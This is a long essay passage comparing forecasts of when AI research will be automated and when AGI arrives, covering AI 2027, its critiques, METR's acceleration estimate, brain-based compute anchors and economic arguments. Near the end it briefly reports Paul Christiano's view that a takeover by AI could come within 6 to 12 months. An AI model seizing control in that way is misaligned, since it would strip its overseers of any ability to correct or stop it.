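The report distinguishes two kinds of new algorithm. It describes continual learning, better memory and more reliable decisions as "evolutions" of current methods, and predicts that AGI will need some of them. Automated researchers should be fairly good at evolutions, because they can start from working code and compare each change with the existing model. A "paradigm shift", such as a completely new architecture or training procedure, is much harder to predict. An early version may do worse than current models on every test, so an automated lab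 that relied on test scores would turn away from it.

The report also considers the worry that discoveries keep getting harder. It cites an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. The report estimates that effective computing power, which combines more spending, better chips and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. As the report acknowledges, the additional AI researchers would supply only the thinking, and the experiments may still have to get larger.

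### Byrnes's case for a new method first

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a new method and then very rapid improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that language models will never reach AGI, however much training or software people add. He regards the human cortex as a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and notes that people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain's design. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers have yet to discover. In an interview, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he describes the AI he has in mind as based on actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system chooses actions and another estimates how well things are going.

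Byrnes guesses that the discovery is 5 to 25 years away. Once the new method does anything that looks relevant to AGI, he expects superintelligence to take 0 to 30 more person-years of research, over at most about two years. He also thinks a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system with a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² calculations. That is twice as many as RoboJEPA needed before it could push an object toward a target in simulation. Byrnes bases this estimate on his view of what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay.

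On this view, recursive self-improvement comes too late to matter much, because a system good enough to do excellent AI research would be good at everything else too. The dexterity project would also be unnecessary. People get much better at using an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and Byrnes expects AGI to do the same.

Byrnes thinks language-model agents will not discover the new method themselves and will help only in the way that Google and programming libraries do. That was easier to believe in 2025, before a mathematician working with Claude settled the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of a hard problem that might have an elegant solution. His low estimate of the computing power needed also weakens his argument, because agents do best when experiments are small and need little computing power, and a data center could run an enormous number of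 experiments that each fit on one graphics card.

A proof can be checked, but Byrnes expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, so an agent would have no rising score to follow. If language models do fail to find the missing idea, the lack of such feedback is probably the reason.

A commenter on the essay questions how suddenly the new method would arrive. The commenter expects a weaker, less efficient version to come first, which companies would probably combine with language models. More than a year before anyone can train superintelligence on a gaming card, the commenter expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Language models also have a simple core, which would fit in a 30-page guide, but they still took years of engineering. This argument is more convincing than Byrnes's two-year limit,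 since companies already own the clusters and would have good reason to use them on a promising but inefficient method. Automated research would then matter after the breakthrough, even if humans had made the breakthrough themselves.

### Broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think research gets too much credit for progress. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will advance mainly through more computing infrastructure and will affect the world mainly by doing ordinary jobs. They estimate that research and development accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in US labor productivity since 1988, or roughly a fifth. Much of the rest came from investment in equipment and buildings, better management and learning on the job.

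These figures describe the whole economy and are little help in determining what makes AI models better. Erdil and Barnett's argument about AI itself rests on the need for experiments. One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. They argue that if replacing experiments with thinking were as hard as replacing capital with labor, a software intelligence explosion would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. They admit that nobody had a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

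They also argue that a researcher's job takes a wider range of skills than people assume. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of the 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists, and only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. They conclude that by the time AI can do everything a researcher does, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine work.

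This argument applies poorly to AI research. The most important task on the medical list is handling toxic materials safely, whereas an AI researcher's experiments run on computers. Companies can also choose which skills to train. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that labs will concentrate on skills that speed up their own research, so teachers and novelists will be automated later and more abruptly than researchers. Anthropic's experience fits that prediction so far, since Claude already writes most of the company's code. But agents still lack skills that AI research needs, such as managing a long and vaguely defined project. Erdil and Barnett emphasize these skills, and many other jobs need them too.

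Their argument is stronger where research depends on the physical world. AI can speed up the supply of chips or robots only if the companies that make them and their suppliers use it widely. The automated lab would get its touch sensors much sooner if the factory that makes them had already automated its work.

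## Forecasts built on automating AI research

Forecasters who expect automated research to lead to AGI usually estimate its arrival in stages. They first estimate when a company will have an automated coder, because programming has the most data. Then they estimate how long people alone would need to get from there to the next stage, such as a superhuman AI researcher, and divide that time by how much they expect AI to speed up the work. If people would need four years and AI makes progress five times as fast, the step takes less than ten months.

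Forecasters usually date the arrival of the automated coder by extending a trend. Their forecasts for the later steps depend on how much AI speeds up research, which they mostly had to guess until 2026.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

Suppose an AI could replace a company's programmers once it succeeded at 80% of the tasks that take a person a work-year, or about 2,000 hours. If the best model has an 80% time horizon of 4 hours, that horizon has to double

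log₂(2,000 / 4) ≈ 9 times

This takes three years at the recent rate of about four months per doubling, or a little over five years at the older rate of seven months.

The 4-hour figure is Claude Mythos Preview's score from April 2026, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2029 or summer 2031. A moderate error in the score would change these dates little, because a true horizon of 2 hours would add only one doubling. Using a different kind of task would change them more. Naam puts the 80% horizon for real research tasks at OpenAI at only about 16 minutes in October 2026. A work-year is almost 13 doublings from there, which would take until early 2031 even at four months each.

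The work-year requirement is also a guess, and forecasters have used values from six work-weeks to ten years. The dates below all start from 4 hours in April 2026.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | 7 months each | 4 months each | 4 months at first, each 8% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (six weeks) | 6.0 | autumn 2029 | spring 2028 | late 2027 |
| 2,000 hours (1 year) | 9.0 | summer 2031 | spring 2029 | mid-2028 |
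| 6,000 hours (3 years) | 10.6 | mid-2032 | autumn 2029 | autumn 2028 |
| 20,000 hours (10 years) | 12.3 | mid-2033 | spring 2030 | end of 2028 |

In the last column, the doublings get quicker. If the first takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 8% less time than the one before (T = 4, d = 0.92), nine doublings take 26 months instead of 36. The required horizon also matters less when doublings shorten. Raising it from six weeks to ten years delays the automated coder by one year, compared with about two years if every doubling takes four months.

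One reason to expect shorter doublings is that AI will speed up the research that produces them. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project's reply to a pseudonymous computational physicist, argues that doublings would get easier even without that feedback, for two reasons. First, if an AI can do at least 80% of everything people can do, however long the task, its 80% horizon is infinite. A horizon that doubles at a fixed rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings must speed up at some point before such an AI exists. Second, getting from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes specialized knowledge, whereas getting from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing up work and catching mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long job to another, so progress on long tasks should come faster.

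The first argument doesn't determine when the doublings start to shorten, and the trend could stay steady until shortly before the end. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the rate of shortening from his own experience of coding. He judged that each doubling should be about 7% easier than the last when he compared jobs that take hours with jobs that take weeks, and 30% easier when he compared weeks with years. The group settled on a median of 8%, partly because 30% fits past data badly. That figure rests mostly on Lifland's intuition, and it moves the date of a one-year horizon from spring 2029 to mid-2028.

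The trend could also flatten, as most growth eventually does. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts this but replies that people are bad at predicting when it will happen. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted that progress would level off, but the next model was already well above the predicted curve. One failed prediction doesn't show whether the trend will last another nine doublings.

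### "AI 2027"

The best-known forecast of this kind is "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which a leading company automates coding in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence within the year. Its underlying *Timelines Forecast* uses a milestone called the superhuman coder, defined as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. This milestone is slightly more demanding than the automated coder in the group's later work.

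The forecasters estimated when it would arrive in two ways. In one, they extended the trend in METR's time horizons, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave roughly equal weight to a constant doubling time and to one that shrank by 10% with each doubling. In the other, called "benchmarks and gaps", they first estimated when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. They then added time for each difference between those tasks and real work, such as the need to handle much larger programs.

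AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gave a 15% chance that a superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher. If it was not, the forecast estimated that people working without AI would need a median of four years to get from one to the other, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. It expected the superhuman coder to make algorithms improve five times as fast. At a constant fivefold speed-up, four years of work would take about ten months and ten years of work would take two years. Both would take less time if the speed-up grew along the way.

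The AI 2027 scenario moves faster than its writers expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, group leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped with the estimates, expected the superhuman coder to take about three times as long as the group's forecasters did.

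### titotal's criticism

In June 2025, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the forecast's code. The main target was the curve with shortening doublings. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter, infinitely many doublings fit into

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The starting horizon does not appear in this sum, so a model that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would still reach an infinite horizon in 45 months. For any later date, the formula gives meaningless complex numbers. When a Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the full simulation still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

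The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In its view, the speed of doubling depends on what AI can do, so an AI with a horizon of nanoseconds would be much further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. This is a reasonable defense of the idea behind the curve, but not of the 2025 simulation, which treated the starting horizon and the doubling time as separate inputs.

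Running the model backwards exposed an actual mistake. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022 because of AI's help, but one of the forecasters had put the figure at 3% to 30%. The group traced this to a bug in how the speed-up grew between its starting value of 1.1 and its value of 8.5 at the superhuman coder. Halfway through, the code used the geometric mean of the two numbers:

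√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had intended to do this only with the part above 1, which gives a much smaller speed-up:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

Fixing the bug moved the median for the superhuman coder back nine months. After all the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the group itself, the time-horizon method with Lifland's inputs gave a median of November 2029 instead of August 2027. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500. It regards revisions of this size as normal in a young field, which may be true, but the original median was off by more than two years for reasons unrelated to AI.

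The second method had its own problems. To predict when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve whose upper limit they had set by hand, a third above the best human score. When titotal estimated the limit from the data instead, the curve showed AI already near its maximum. The simulation used dates that each forecaster had entered rather than the fitted curve. The AI Futures Project says these dates were judgments informed by the curve, and agrees that the write-up was unclear. *Comments on AI 2027* objects more broadly to the method, because people have usually discovered new gaps once AI had closed the ones they knew about. A reply in the same discussion is that the older benchmarks were more obviously far from real work.

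titotal's simplest criticism has held up best. With only 11 data points, very different curves fit equally well. Two of titotal's curves, each with three adjustable numbers, are almost indistinguishable on the past data, but by 2030 one reaches an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. In a set of six curves, one never reaches the superhuman coder, and the others reach it between 2026 and the mid-2030s. The AI Futures Project likes this part of the critique but disagrees with titotal about what to do about it. titotal offers no competing date and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The group answers that people who reject models still have to make decisions, such as whether to start law school, and will then rely on intuition alone.

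### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model, which simulates the automation of coding, then of research taste, and then the feedback that follows. Capability in the model depends on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The group found that the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of the change came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated.

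The medians have moved a lot since then.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the move in April mainly to faster progress in coding. They had assumed time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. After new models and a revised set of METR's tasks, Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With steady four-month doublings, this change alone brings the date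 forward by about six months.

They found some support in a comparison of real events with "AI 2027". If events kept moving at 65% of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in 2028. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly came from measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, and that AI's uplift was only 17% of what the story had predicted. A defender of the forecast replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

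By August, the group had become less comfortable with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to date it, and prefer the one based on coding uplift. Its simplest version assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

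log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The result depends heavily on the uplift in August, which is hard to measure. METR estimated 1.04 to 1.2 from its second trial with programmers, which is probably too low, and Anthropic's staff estimated 4. A starting uplift of 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and a starting uplift of 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

The five-month doubling time is even less certain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the usual trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. He argued that staff who overestimate their uplift by a constant amount would still report the right trend. This holds only if their overestimates don't grow as they become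 more enthusiastic about the tools.

The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guessed how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views, so the agreement is stronger evidence of his consistency than of the dates' accuracy.

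The forecasters also adjusted their final medians for factors the model leaves out. Lifland moved his later because earlier models had contained mistakes and because data might run short. Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland's range of dates was wide, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that none would exist before October 2070.

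Since August, the group's model has included the time needed to train a new system before software improvements take effect, which makes the later stages somewhat slower. The forecasts also now assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so they would not be proved wrong if a government stopped all AI training in 2027.

### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Crediting AI with METR's rough 80% of the extra 0.9 gives about the same number:

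1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

The August inputs show why. An uplift of 2 that grows at Kokotajlo's rate reaches about 2.5 by November. If coding is 40% of the work and better methods supply half of all progress, as in the invented example used earlier for Amdahl's law, an uplift of 2.5 in coding makes overall progress only about 1.16 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would make it only 1.33 times as fast. The real model is more detailed and lets AI help choose experiments too, but it also turns a large gain in coding into a much smaller gain in overall progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the same judgment. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

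The model could have been right only if METR's result is wrong, which is possible. METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be 1.24, within the range Greenblatt expected. If METR's result is right, either the uplift in August was well above 2 or uplift affects the pace of progress more strongly than the model assumes. Lifland and colleagues tried changing the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion. In December 2025, the group had made its model predict slower progress by lowering the benefit expected from AI before full automation. METR's result suggests that the group may have overcorrected.

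With the model in doubt, Lifland and colleagues turned to several simpler methods for dating the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Staff's own estimates, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
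| Uplift per index point | The growing effect of each extra capability point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software intelligence explosion | sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research-taste method is the most informative because it doesn't depend on the feedback getting stronger. If progress continues at the past year's pace, AI's taste reaches the required level in 2027. But the forecasters have to estimate how much taste current models have and how much a superhuman researcher needs, with little data on either. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research in August put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

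The earliest date, February 2027, deserves the least weight. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only simulations that had been very unlikely under the model in August. If those came true for the reasons built into the model, the remaining steps would be quick, but if the model reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons, its extreme cases are a poor guide to the next few months. In the typical simulation that passes the filter, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. OpenAI researchers say that people still supplied all the main pretraining ideas for GPT-6 Astra, which came out that month. AI could still have had that level of taste, since a median researcher seldom supplies a main idea either, but their account hardly suggests that research is about to run without people. The predicted dates became later when Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to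 match an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026.

Most of the six dates rely on data from one company over about a year, so they don't independently confirm one another. A mistake in Anthropic's capability scores, or in METR's judgment about what caused the acceleration, would move several of them at once. The labor-uplift method relies on staff's own estimates, which are probably too high. That would make the method's mid-2028 date too early, although Lifland and colleagues think an exponential curve may understate future growth.

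All the participating forecasters now consider a superhuman AI researcher likely to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. This is a stricter standard than a purely cognitive definition of AGI. The short gap between the two milestones depends on automated researchers quickly acquiring abilities outside AI research. METR's report contains much less evidence about that than about the speed of research.

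### Other forecasts

Several other people and organizations have given dates for something similar, but their milestones differ.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which would still work under human supervision, by March 2028. This date is a company target, not a probability estimate.

In his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI research and development will run without human involvement by the end of 2028. His milestone, an AI that can build its own successor unaided, is stricter than OpenAI's, but such an AI wouldn't have to match people at teaching or nursing.

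METR's own simple model predicts considerably slower progress, with 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. METR published the model before the investigation at Anthropic, so the two don't contradict each other.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that METR's report should make forecast dates earlier but thinks the AI Futures Project has moved its dates too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He warns that when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the date a lot.

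In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said he saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He was speaking for himself. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible takeover by AI in 6 to 12 months. Christiano was describing a danger, not giving a median date for AGI, and "reasonable chance" could mean 10% or 40%. Mother Jones found that even among people who worry about such disasters, most think they are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

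## Forecasts that wait for general capability or new breakthroughs

Someone who doubts that automated research will lead to AGI has to estimate its arrival some other way. Some forecasters compare computers with brains. Others judge how far off the missing ideas are, or how fast an economy can change. Surveys collect estimates from hundreds of researchers, whatever their reasoning.

### Comparing computers with brains

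In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second. He combined this with Moore's law and predicted human-level AI in 2029, according to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*. The brain estimate covers only the computing power needed to run a mind, but a model also has to learn, which takes far more.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate the cost of the learning. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when people could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method has five steps:

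1. Estimate how much calculation a human brain does, roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assume that a transformative model needs about that much or somewhat more.
2. Estimate how much calculation it would take to train such a model, using several comparisons with biology, called anchors.
3. Lower that requirement each year as algorithms improve.
4. Estimate the largest training run anyone could pay for each year, from chip prices and likely budgets.
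5. For each year, work out the probability that the affordable run is at least as large as the required one.

Most of the uncertainty is in the second step. A brain runs for about a billion seconds by the age of 32, so the calculation in one person's upbringing comes to 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations. Another anchor counts the calculation in all the nervous systems that evolution went through to produce people, about 10⁴¹ operations. In between, Cotra supposed that a brain-sized network learns the way current networks do. The cost then depends on how long the system must act before it finds out how well it did:

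training compute = operations per second × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

Suppose, using rounded numbers for illustration, that a model performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs 10¹⁴ lessons. Training then takes 10³⁰ operations if each lesson lasts a second, and about 3 × 10³⁷ if each lasts a year. If affordable computing power grows tenfold every three years, that difference alone would move the forecast date by more than two decades.

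Cotra put 90% of the weight on the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. The best-guess version gave about a 46% chance that the necessary computing power would be affordable by 2050, as Hadshar recounts. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that he found Cotra's forecast the most informative of its kind.

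Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the method treats computing power as the main obstacle. The method therefore assumes that people will find the right algorithms by the time they can afford to run them, which supporters of the direct route doubt. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 20 times as many as a human upbringing, and GPT-4 still couldn't retain what it learned from experience. Cotra gave the upbringing anchor little weight, so this doesn't refute her, but it does show that we learn little when a model passes an anchor.

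Cotra moved her median to 2040 in a 2022 update, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research might be enough. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, she expected 99% of fully remote jobs to be automatable in 13 years. Daniel Kokotajlo expected this in four years and the economist Ege Erdil in 40.

Once models could do useful work, forecasters could base their estimates on model performance, a better guide than comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Model still estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs, but it derives the amount from METR's time horizons, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains. Epoch AI's GATE model, which Erdil discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, connects the growth of computing power to automation across the economy.

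*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) uses a different form of the brain comparison. Erdil expects running AI workers to take at least as much computing power as the human brains they replace. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁴. All of NVIDIA's data center chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, or a two-thousandth as much. If that total doubled every year, it would overtake human brains in about 11 years. A tenfold error in the estimate for a single brain, which is easily possible, would change that figure by more than three years. Erdil instead expects that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year will buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

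### When the missing ideas might arrive

Hassabis has changed his forecast more than most. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide. By May 2026 he was suggesting it could arrive in 2030 or possibly sooner. In a profile that Mint carried in October, he expected AGI within two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He had by then become Alphabet's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chair.

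In ten months, his forecast moved from between late 2030 and late 2035 to between late 2028 and late 2029. Some of this shift may come from imprecise remarks. The Free Press Journal (2026) points out that news outlets give different figures for what he said earlier in the year.

Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress with AI agents, which Hassabis in May called a practice run for AGI. Hassabis also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject more seriously, which is a good reason to read his range as part forecast and part warning. He hasn't said that anyone has solved continual learning or the other problems on his list. Two or three years is little time to discover a major idea, build a large model around it and fix what goes wrong, so his new range makes most sense if he now thinks existing methods will be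 nearly enough.

Hassabis thinks scientific invention may be the last ability to arrive. His "Einstein Test" would check whether a system trained only on knowledge from before 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A failure would be harder to interpret than a pass, because there is far less text from before 1911 than today's models train on.

LeCun has estimated that human-level AI is ten or more years away. "It almost always takes longer," he told Time, as quoted in *AGI Forecasting*. He expects systems to get good at language well before they can predict and plan in the physical world. Because he thinks most of the industry is working on the wrong kind of model, his date depends on both how hard the problem is and when the industry changes direction.

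Since 2018, Rodney Brooks has published dated predictions about robots and AI and scored them every January. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he closed several early, including two for 2028. One was for a robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, and the other was for a robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house. Brooks had seen no reliable demonstration of either and was confident that no company would deploy them before 2028.

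These are his main open predictions about robots and AI:

| Ability | Brooks's date |
|---|---|
| A robot that copes with almost any US home, as an expensive product | not before 2030 |
| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | not before 2030; by 2040, he hopes |
| An AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | not before 2030 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | not before 2048 |
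| A robot that understands itself, or understands people as a six-year-old does | not before 2050 |

Brooks uses "ongoing existence" to mean that no day repeats another for an AI system, whereas he says every day is a repeat for current AI. This is close to continual learning, which is also on Hassabis's list. But Brooks wants it first at the level of a mouse, before moving on to a dog, and he puts an understanding of other people last.

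A "no earlier than" date sets only a lower bound. "Not before 2048" is correct if the robot dog arrives in 2049 or never, so a good score shows that Brooks can tell when other people are too optimistic, but not that he knows when the technology will arrive. The robot predictions are much easier to score than the last one, since people already disagree about whether language models understand anything. A model could fail every test in the table, except possibly those involving the mouse and the child, and still count as AGI under a definition that covers only cognitive work.

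### Arguments from the whole economy

In April 2025, Erdil gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, down from 40 years in 2023 for a nearly identical milestone. His main argument for a late date concerns money. He estimated that the AI industry would earn about $20 trillion a year if it did all the world's remote work. US jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in wages. He multiplied that by four to cover the whole world, which gives about $30 trillion, then lowered the total to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

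He then used NVIDIA's revenue to track the industry's growth. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023, annualized revenue had risen by a fairly steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, where the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His precedent was the revenue of internet companies, which doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew much more slowly after the dot-com crash.

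So far, revenue has followed the fast path. In November 2026 NVIDIA reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Annualized revenue therefore rose by an average of nearly $60 billion each quarter, about three times the steady growth that had worried Erdil. From an annualized $463 billion, revenue needs another 5.4 doublings to reach $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would get there in the spring of 2032, close to the date in the original calculation. If the next doubling takes a year and growth then slows by 30% with each doubling, it would get there around the end of 2040.

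So the slowdown that Erdil expected hadn't begun 19 months later, though this is little evidence about the later doublings. Revenue is also an awkward measure of capability, because AI might be able to do a job years before anyone pays for it to do so, or might become so cheap that it does the job for a hundredth of a human's wages.

Erdil's second reason for doubt is that computers' speed advantage over people varies by task. They are billions of times faster at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but he estimated that they are less than ten times faster at research tasks that an agent carries out over many steps. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that evolution prepared people for. The last remote jobs to be automated would therefore be those that combine long projects, images and repeated action, and AI would at first do them slowly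 and at high cost.

He is uncertain about all of this, giving full automation of remote work within ten years a 30% chance and a tenfold acceleration from software alone about 10%. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for US economic growth above 5% a year is 2055 to 2060, so he expects a long wait for AI's largest effects even after it can do the work.

That wait is the main subject of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" although both transformed society. They separate the invention of a method from its development into products and from the spread of those products. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. In a set of slides with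 the same title, Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it will be useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have large economic effects over decades and don't give a date for AGI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan's later comments as describing a gradual path to something very like AGI over the next few decades. If that reading is right, he and Kapoor disagree with other forecasters mainly about speed, and "normal" is a strange word for the outcome.

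Some readers came round to Narayanan and Kapoor's view because GPT-5 disappointed them. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two objected that one product release should hardly change anyone's view of where AI is going. They would presumably say the same about a release that impressed people. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but calls this the wrong question.

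The argument about slow adoption is strong for hospitals and law firms but weakest for AI companies, which develop the tools, use them immediately and can reorganize their work without anyone's permission. Anthropic handed most of its coding to Claude in little over a year. Slow adoption elsewhere could delay AGI by limiting revenue or useful feedback, but a company could still have AGI in its own data center long before most offices had changed.

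### What researchers say in surveys

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. It reports responses collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the group behind it, repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and analyzed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

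A more recent survey used a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the round from April and May 2026. To count as AGI in this survey, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

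| Survey | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
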